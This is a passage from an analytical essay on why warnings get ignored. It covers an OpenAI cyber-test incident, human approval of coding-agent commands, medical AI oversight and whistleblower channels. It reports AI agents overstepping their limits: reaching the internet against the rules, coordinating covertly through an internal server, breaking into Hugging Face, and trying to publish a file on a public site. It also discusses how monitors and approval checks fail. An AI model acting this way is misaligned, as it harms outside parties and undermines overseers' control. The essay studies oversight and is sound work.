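4. How many similar alerts came to nothing?

If a limit was written down beforehand, as NASA's figure for O-ring erosion was, nobody can adjust it to fit the outcome. A report from the time shows that at least one person saw the problem. It is harder to establish what people believed because they misremember their own predictions, so notes made at the time are better evidence than later testimony. The number of similar alerts that were not followed by a problem gives an idea of how well such alerts predicted one.

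In the case of the Davis-Besse memos, it is fairly clear that the crew had done what the training department said its instructions forbade, that Dunn reported it, and that some of his colleagues believed the existing instructions were good enough. As is usually the case, there is no count of similar memos that came to nothing.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI tested how well its newest models could hack. It gave AI agents a set of exercises called ExploitGym, in closed environments meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in these tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they expected to find solutions to the exercises there.

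OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) reports that staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. Agents on separate tasks had been leaving one another notes on an internal server, which OpenAI calls a message board. The first note, on 12 May, was only a request for a missing file.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and saw internet access that was not allowed | OpenAI describes no response |
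| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5–6 July | The server had failed late on 4 July, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it | They rebuilt the server and blocked the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resumed |
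| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led responders to the hacking tests, and then to evidence linking them to Hugging Face | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, and told Hugging Face the next day |

Agents had clearly crossed a stated limit. OpenAI calls the internet access in May "disallowed", and the closed environment existed largely to prevent it. But OpenAI mentions no rule about what staff had to do when agents crossed the limit. It is now listing the behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, and clarifying who can decide to pause or end a test. The staff on call on 27 June may therefore have had little to guide them.

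People also recognised at least part of the problem at the time. By 27 June, some of OpenAI's own responders had worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the board's existence and the significance of the messages were "not apparent to leaders" in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. Another team had seen an agent using the board nearly six weeks before those dates.

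It is much less clear what the responders believed, because OpenAI has not explained the advice of 27 June. The alert was for an agent scanning the internal network. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, so staff may have thought the test was working as intended. In early July they had an obvious flaw to fix, and they fixed it and reported it to the server software's developer. The sociologist Barry Turner used the word "decoy" for a problem that distracts people from a bigger one. The server flaw was real, but fixing it may have distracted staff from asking why agents on separate tasks were working together.

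OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts were false alarms. Pausing the tests for two days after each alert would take up 24 days a year if alerts came once a month, which a company could probably accept, but if they came every day it could never finish a test. By the time the on-call staff gave their advice on 27 June, however, responders had confirmed that agents were doing something nobody had intended. Confirmed cases are presumably much rarer than alerts, so pausing for each one would have delayed testing less.

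Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. The hacking tests stopped for a day or two in early July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed. A pause helps only if people use it to find out what is wrong, and the leaders did not know about the message board. Acting in May might have done more good, because the model that later did most of the damage was still in training while the message board was in use. But staff had less evidence then to justify stopping anything.

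OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. That seems fair for May, when a few notes between agents did not make an attack on another company look likely. It is too generous for 27 June, when responders had identified the behaviour and the on-call staff let it continue. Unexplained cooperation between hacking agents was reason enough to stop until somebody could explain it, whether or not anyone could predict the break-in.

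OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity that triggered them, unless the teams can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch, when they had to show that launching was unsafe. OpenAI's rule will cause some needless pauses, and the company has not estimated how many.

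OpenAI says its new monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Hindsight may also have influenced this claim, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. It has not published the system's false-alarm rate. Even a timely alert might not have been enough, since the test continued after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

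OpenAI's list of key technical events includes the responders' work on 5 July and the alert of 19 July. The alert of 27 June and the team's observation in May appear only in the main text, so a reader who relied on the list would not learn that staff had noticed the message board before the outage.

### The e-mails to executives

On 29 September the New York Times reported that two employees had warned OpenAI's top executives months before the incident. The employees were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*). The reporters, who had seen the messages, say the executives ignored the warnings. According to an AI-generated summary published with the article, the reason was release deadlines, and OpenAI replied that it is committed to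 safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

The employees wrote before the break-in and seem to have identified a real gap. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on the coding agents its staff used, rather than on research tests like these. But the e-mails, as the newspaper describes them, were less specific than Dunn's memo. An executive who took them seriously would have had good reason to extend the monitoring, but would not have known which test to stop.

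"Ignored" could mean that executives did not read the e-mails, read them and disagreed, or agreed but put the work off until after a release. The last would be the most serious, because they would have known of the gap and accepted the risk.

### What each explanation makes of the case

The idea that people stop checking reliable systems fits the gap in monitoring quite well. OpenAI trusted the closed environment to hold and concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning elsewhere. The idea is less convincing for the responders, who investigated both the alert of 27 June and the outage. A log of what they opened on 27 June, and for how long, would show whether they examined the messages or only glanced at them.

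Misleading indicators may have contributed to the decision to resume testing. On 6 July, after the rebuild, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses and failed. Anyone who saw this would have thought the repair had worked, but about 35 hours later an agent succeeded. OpenAI has not said whether anyone was watching, or what staff checked before they restarted the tests. If they relied on the server running normally again, they were using a poor indicator of whether the agents were contained.

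The advice of 27 June would be easier to defend if most alerts from hacking tests were harmless. To judge this, an outsider would need to know how many alerts such tests had produced over the previous months and what share of them mattered. It would be more useful to know how often responders had confirmed that agents were communicating without permission. Letting the test continue was an understandable mistake if responders had found 50 harmless cases of this kind before June, but earlier false alarms would hardly excuse it if this was only the first or second case.

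The events also resemble the shuttle programme's history with its O-rings. In both cases, staff saw something that should not have happened, then something worse, and work continued each time. But Vaughan's theory requires a group that compares each anomaly with those it has already accepted. At OpenAI, the team that saw the message board in May, the staff on call in June and the leaders in July may have been different people, each dealing with the problem for the first time.

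The best evidence for the view that people stay silent or are disbelieved is that responders knew about the message board in June and leaders did not know about it in July. Fear of speaking up need not be the reason, since the responders may have recorded the board in a report that nobody senior read, much as Fujitsu's engineers recorded bugs that never reached the courts. The e-mails are a clearer case of people speaking up without result, though any replies from the executives could change that impression.

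The most likely explanation, based on the published evidence, is that information did not reach people with the authority to act on it. The notes from 27 June could overturn this. If the on-call staff knew what the other team had seen in May and took it as a sign that such behaviour was harmless, OpenAI had begun to accept the anomaly as normal. But if they had never heard about it, the warning had already failed to get through a month earlier. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, but has not said whether it will publish the notes.

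## Does human approval of automated actions add protection?

On 27 June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI considered stopping a hacking test but let it continue. Two weeks later, agents in such tests broke into Hugging Face. Many laws and company policies rely on people like these staff, who monitor an automated system and can stop it. Critics argue that these people often cannot do the job, and that human approval may even do harm because it reassures everyone else.

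### Rules that keep a person in charge

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. The best known is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Another 14 stress that officials may overrule the algorithm. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

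An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having an official click "approve" each time. Britain's data protection regulator has said that such rubber-stamping does not count as human involvement, but someone still has to prove that it is happening. Officials who do exercise judgement may exercise it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often rejected an algorithm's advice, detaining defendants whom it had recommended for release. This was a mistake only if the algorithm's advice was better, but Green also cites evidence that judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

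Green mentions one encouraging case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the mistakes made by a tool that predicts whether a child will be taken from home. But Green thinks most of the evidence suggests that people don't reliably catch an algorithm's errors, and that a requirement for human oversight lets agencies adopt bad algorithms and then blame junior staff when the algorithms fail. Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

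Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a similar case about AI agents. Someone using an agent has to do their own work, follow actions that arrive faster than they can read them, and keep granting permission. This leads to approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less and less because almost all of them are harmless. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that relying on agents erodes the skills needed to supervise them, which updates Bainbridge's point about lost practice. They suggest that the problem could reinforce itself, because models trained on users' approvals may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept. They did not measure this effect.

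Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight often fails but think good design can make it work. They distinguish three things an overseer might achieve, from least to most demanding: taking control when the AI reaches its limits (handover), detecting errors, and working with the AI to do better than either could alone (synergy). An arrangement can succeed at one of these and fail at another. A person who approves an agent's commands has to detect errors, and most rules assume that people will be good at this.

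### What Article 14 requires, and when

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. The company supplying a system must enable overseers to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias.

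The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the settings where a false match could do the most damage.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for one category of uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first category includes employment, education, law enforcement and the courts, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation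 Timeline*, which attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. An agent that writes ordinary software does not obviously belong in either category, so Article 14 may never cover most of the approvals that programmers give.

The AI Act's duty to make people aware of automation bias looks weak, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on AI providers and neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can print a warning in the manual, but the hospital that buys the system decides how many cases each doctor must review in an hour.

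Traditional compliance tests also cannot easily deal with a requirement for "effective" oversight, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out. An inspector can confirm in a few minutes that a stop button works, but would need an experiment to find out whether the operator would press it in time.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

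Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has run an experiment of this kind. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. In an alternative called auto mode, another AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then usually finds a safer route or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

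Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the company hired 1,053 paid professional testers for what it called a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, even if the tester approved the request.

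Testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that the check allowed. The rest of the breakdown follows from those figures:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
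| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the human and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 13.6% for human approval alone and 89.0% for the check alone. Adding human approval to the check would therefore have raised protection by 0.6 percentage points.

Human approval adds protection if people catch what the automated check misses. These testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. At the higher rate they would have caught about 17 of the 116 allowed commands, so the six they did catch are unlikely to reflect chance alone. Some commands probably looked harmless to both the testers and the check.

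Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's performance stayed the same. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

Fatigue cannot be the main problem, however, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation and shorter shifts, but even if these kept every tester as alert as at the start, testers would still catch only about one dangerous command in six.

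### How far the result can be trusted

Anthropic sells Claude Code and wants people to let it run for longer. The company also built the check and presumably chose the commands. But the check caught more than six times as many commands as the testers did, and a favourable choice of commands seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in an earlier test the check stopped only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff, so it did not succeed by blocking nearly everything. Anthropic does not report how often the testers in its experiment rejected harmless commands, so readers cannot tell whether the testers became worse at telling good commands from bad or just less willing to reject commands.

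A more serious limit is that testers were not working on their own projects. They had little to lose and may not have known which files or servers mattered. The earlier test suggests why this matters. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what a user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, someone had asked the agent to "clean up" some work without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant by such a request, so by using hired testers the experiment left out the advantage that people are most likely to have over the check.

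In May and June 2026, Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions of real work that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how common such harm is in either mode.

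The experiment is good evidence that clicking through permission requests, as most people do, gives little protection. It is much weaker evidence about careful engineers who read each command. Anthropic seems to draw the same distinction, because it still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Careful review may be rare, though. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, and many other users have set up rules that let nearly any command through.

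A safeguard that stops 13.6% of dangerous commands is better than none, provided nobody takes more risks because of it. If a company lets its agents attempt 16% more dangerous commands because it believes somebody is watching, about as many will get through as if there were no approvals (1.16 × 0.864 ≈ 1). Green's worry about false security therefore matters in practice, because a small increase in confidence is enough to cancel out the benefit of a weak check.

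Because every user depends on the same automated check, an attacker who finds a harmful command that it allows can use that command against all of them, whereas human reviewers, even tired ones, will not all make the same mistake. But a company can also improve a shared check for everyone at once. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking Anthropic's check. After Anthropic strengthened it, the share of these attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

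### Asking about plans instead of commands

Claude Code sometimes shows the user a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. So the same people who approve nearly every command are willing to reject a plan.

A rejection rate is different from a detection rate, so users who reject plans 13 times as often as commands aren't necessarily 13 times as vigilant about plans. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who rejects 3% of commands is already rejecting far too many. Users may also have more to object to in a plan. For example, they may turn down a safe plan because they want a different feature.

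Even so, the difference suggests asking people to review plans rather than individual commands. Users are the best authority on whether a plan matches what they want. To judge a command, they often need to know what it will do on a particular machine, and the answer may not be on the screen. There are also far fewer plans to review. If a session produces 60 permission requests and each takes half a minute to read properly, a user will need half an hour to read them all, but could read one plan carefully in five minutes.

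Approving a plan does not control what the agent does later. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to the agent's actions, though it may not be one. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. No sensible plan would have included that step, so the user could not have objected to it in advance. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

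On this evidence, the best division of labour is for people to approve the aim and the main steps while an automated check examines each action. The check would refer only the few cases that depend on what the user meant to a person. Nobody seems to have tested this combination against the alternatives.

### Radiologists who find more cancers with AI

Supporters of human oversight can cite large medical trials in which doctors working with AI have done well. The best example is a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI, which is the usual practice. In the other, an AI system rated each scan, then one radiologist read the less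 suspicious scans and two read the most suspicious, with the AI helping them look for cancers.

Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The number of scan readings also fell by 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI.

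This is strong evidence that AI helps radiologists, but it does not show that human approval adds protection, because the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone. If the AI alone would have found the same 80.5% of cancers with the same number of false alarms, the radiologists added nothing to detection. If it would have found fewer cancers or raised many more false alarms, they added a good deal.

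The group without AI is more informative about people. Fewer than seven in 1,000 of those women turned out to have cancer, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists in such programmes as reading hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of the disease. The radiologists still found almost three-quarters of the cancers, so people can do repetitive work in which nearly every case is harmless and catch most of the dangerous ones. Unlike Anthropic's testers, the radiologists had years of training and no task other than reading scans, and two of them looked at each scan.

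### What happens when the AI is wrong

The Swedish trial measured average results, and an AI that is usually right will improve those a lot. An overseer is useful when the AI is wrong, and results in those cases are much worse.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems, and no patient depended on the result, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists but not how often this happens in practice.

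In another study in the review, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. The study was small and included an unusual number of AI errors, but it suggests that how well people catch errors alone may be a poor guide to how well they will catch them as a backstop to a machine.

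The same applies to the combined figure of 89.6% from Anthropic's experiment, which rests on the assumption that people who knew about the automated check would behave like testers who reviewed commands by themselves. They might relax, as the students with a computer assistant did in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, or they might do better because the check would have removed most of the requests that wore the testers out.

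Training does not seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of doctors who could consult an AI model if they wished. According to Sánchez, all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those whose model gave wrong advice in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

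Explanations help only a little. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on research led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan, in which a systematically wrong AI model cut clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the model also gave explanations, accuracy still fell by about nine points. Under Article 14, overseers should take account of the tools available for interpreting a system, but this result suggests those tools offer limited protection.

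People can also fail by rejecting good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without the AI model GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors who had GPT-4 could in principle have matched that score by adopting its answers, so leaving the final decision to them lowered the score. The researchers did not measure why. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, so the first result may depend on the task.

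### Losing the skill to disagree

Mitchell and colleagues claim that oversight wears down the overseer. The best evidence so far that people get worse with time is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and some now use AI that marks them on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

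A fall of that size would be worrying, but the study was not randomised. Patients may have differed between the two periods, particularly if doctors used the AI for those they thought most likely to have growths. Sánchez, whose search found no other direct evidence of lost skill, treats the result as an early signal.

Patients could still be better off overall. In a separate trial, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a clinic's detection rate rose by those 14 points with AI and fell by six without it, its average rate would rise as long as it used AI in more than about 30% of procedures. This estimate is rough because it combines two quite different groups of patients, and it leaves out the doctor's role as overseer. A doctor who has become worse at finding growths unaided is less able to notice one that the AI fails to mark, and the average would not show this loss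 until the AI started to miss more.

### Arrangements in which people do help

Sánchez suggests that people benefit from AI when they can easily check its output. A radiologist may be able to check a spot that AI has marked on a scan just by looking at it, while a doctor checking a written diagnosis has to redo most of the diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. Sánchez calls the idea a hypothesis, but it also fits the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which people checked even unreliable alarms as long as checking was easy.

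Having people form their own view first also seems to help. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, so it could not sway them. Scans that the AI rated as risky enough went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This process found more cancers than the usual two readers did. Mitchell and colleagues propose that users of AI agents similarly record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. That would be too slow for every command, but reasonable before an agent deletes a customer database.

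Requiring a second reviewer, as Article 14 does for face matches, may add less protection than it appears to. If two reviewers each independently catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they will catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). They will catch fewer if each assumes the other has checked properly. A second reviewer is worth having when both are good, but adding another poor reviewer is a weak substitute for fixing whatever causes the first to miss so many commands.

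Employers could also check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors in an agent's output, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. A reviewer who normally catches half of such errors would miss ten in a row about once in 1,000 times, so ten planted errors are enough to expose someone who has stopped looking. The planted errors would also give reviewers feedback, which approval work usually lacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to workplace surveillance and that people may learn to spot the tests instead of the dangers.

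Some failures are invisible to anyone who approves one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked its record across 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Each doctor had seen only a few alerts and could not have worked this out. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues call for "systemic" oversight, in which people study a system's combined results over days or weeks and can redesign or retrain it. Green goes further and proposes requiring such evidence before anyone uses the system. Neither proposal depends on a person staying alert in front of a screen, so the experiments on approval are not evidence against either.

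### A trial that could settle the question

Most of these studies compare a person with a machine, or people who have a machine with people who don't. To find out whether human approval adds protection, researchers would have to compare an automated check alone with the same check plus a person. For coding agents, they could recruit programmers working on their own projects for several weeks and plant dangerous commands that cannot run, as Anthropic did. One group would approve every command, another would leave everything to the check, a third would use both, and a fourth would approve plans while the check handled commands. The groups have to be separate because people may behave differently once they know a check exists.

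Researchers would also need to count the harmless commands each arrangement blocked and the time it took, because otherwise a group that rejected every command would score best.

The size of such a trial depends on how much protection people add. If the true gain were the 0.6 percentage points implied by Anthropic's figures, researchers would need about 46,000 planted commands in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If programmers on their own projects caught half of what the check missed, about 400 in each group would be enough. A company could therefore use a fairly small trial to find out whether human approval adds enough to be worth the interruptions.

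This is easier to test in breast screening, because the computer can record the AI's assessment of each scan before a radiologist reads the scan. Researchers could then compare the AI's assessments with the decisions radiologists made with the AI's help, without leaving any woman's care to the AI alone. They would have to wait about two years to learn which of the women sent home developed cancer.

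## Do reporting channels and legal protection get warnings acted on?

Someone who reviews an AI agent's commands can reject a dangerous one, but someone who doubts a whole system usually has to persuade another person to stop it. Organisations and legislators have tried to make this easier with hotlines, confidential reporting schemes and whistleblower laws. Most of the evidence is about whether these measures increase the number of concerns people raise, rather than the share that someone acts on.

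### Letting junior crew stop the work

In the 1980s a group of researchers that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, and later the psychologist Karl Weick, studied dangerous workplaces that had few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. Their cases included air traffic control, a power company with a nuclear plant, and US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck.

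Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck had a duty to suspend flight operations if he saw a danger, without asking a superior. The Navy did not punish sailors who turned out to be wrong, and often praised those who were right. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later retold the story of a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and commended the sailor at a ceremony the next day.

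This arrangement means the sailor does not have to convince a chain of managers, each of whom might fail to pass the warning on. It also helps that stopping a landing causes little disruption, since the pilot can usually circle and try again within minutes. Pausing a software test is similar, but postponing a product launch is far more disruptive, so the carriers are weaker evidence that junior staff could be given the same power over launches.

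The researchers chose these organisations for their good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had many accidents. Carriers with worse records may have had the same rule. Studies of disasters alone have the opposite problem, because they leave out organisations with good records.

### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

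The aviation regulator, the FAA, responded by setting up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the scheme, which became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove identifying details before they share a report. A pilot who files within ten days of breaking a rule can also avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. The system has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year in recent years.

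This is good evidence that confidentiality and limited immunity get people to report. It is harder to show how much the reports improved safety. Airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but airlines also adopted better engines, simulators and ground-warning systems. NASA can alert the FAA to a hazard but cannot order anyone to fix it.

A collision near Washington shows how much can depend on analysing reports and acting on them. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA already had the data. Someone needed to analyse it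 and move the helicopter route, and more courage in reporting would not have done either.

### Sagan's evidence from nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses and argued that the organisations involved often learned the wrong lesson or none, even though the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accidental war. The causes of incidents were ambiguous, and commanders had reputations to protect. Officers who expected blame had a reason to leave things out of their reports, and secrecy kept units from learning about each other's mistakes. Sagan also thought that the intense loyalty the optimists admired could lead people to hide problems to protect the institution.

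On 28 October 1962, the last day of the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Operators had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Simulated attacks were still not reliably kept apart from real ones in November 1979, when test data reached live warning screens and showed a large Soviet attack.

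La Porte replied that the researchers had never claimed any organisation could be free of error. The absence of an accidental nuclear war is also some evidence for the military's precautions, though Sagan's cases suggest that luck contributed. The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because they studied situations that differ in how much people could learn. On a carrier deck, many people can see a danger and find out within minutes whether stopping was right. In Sagan's cases, few people knew what had happened, and the disaster they feared had never occurred. The aviation scheme avoids some of the problems Sagan describes by having outsiders collect the reports and by sharing them across the industry.

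### What researchers have measured

The largest study of internal hotlines is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They analysed nearly two million reports from employees of more than 1,000 American listed companies, using records from the hotline operator NAVEX. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and lower government fines. In an earlier summary for the *Harvard Business Review*, Stubben and Welch wrote that, over three years, a company one standard deviation above average in hotline use had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements than the average company.

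A rise in reports is therefore not proof that a company is getting worse. But the study does not show that a hotline prevents lawsuits. Seeing managers fix earlier problems probably makes employees report more, and such managers would prevent lawsuits with or without a hotline.

Estimates of retaliation vary with the cases researchers choose. Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the employees publicly named as the source, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given significantly different duties. In a 2010 survey of federal employees by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of those identified as the source of a report said they had faced threats or reprisals. The fraud cases were public scandals, so 82% is probably far too high for an ordinary complaint,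 but a one-in-three risk would still be enough to deter many people.

Legal protection has often been weak in practice. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected employees who report corporate fraud. The law professor Richard Moberly found that in the Act's first three years, employees won 3.6% of the cases that government investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to a judge. Some of the losing claims were surely bad ones, but those odds would still offer little reassurance to someone deciding whether to speak up. Financial rewards may work better. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% elsewhere.

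Training people to speak up has mixed results. In a randomised trial by Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016), about 70 practising anaesthetists took part in a simulated operation in which colleagues made questionable decisions. Those who had first attended a workshop on speaking up did not challenge the decisions significantly more often than the rest. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it gives little reason to expect much from a single workshop.

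A trial by Anita Tucker and Sara Singer (2015) came closer to testing whether anyone acts on warnings. They randomly selected hospitals for an 18-month programme in which senior managers visited wards, asked staff about problems and worked with them on solutions. On average, the programme lowered staff ratings of performance. Wards did better if they began with easily solved problems, or if a senior manager was responsible for getting problems fixed. Tucker and Singer concluded that the visits helped only when they led to action, so asking staff for concerns and leaving them unresolved may be worse than not asking.

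More reports can lead to fewer fixes if nobody adds staff to deal with them. Suppose a safety team can investigate 50 reports a month. It receives 50, of which 20 describe real faults, and finds all 20. A campaign then doubles the reports to 100, of which 30 describe real faults. If the team still investigates 50 and picks them at random, it will find about 15.

### Whistleblower law for AI companies

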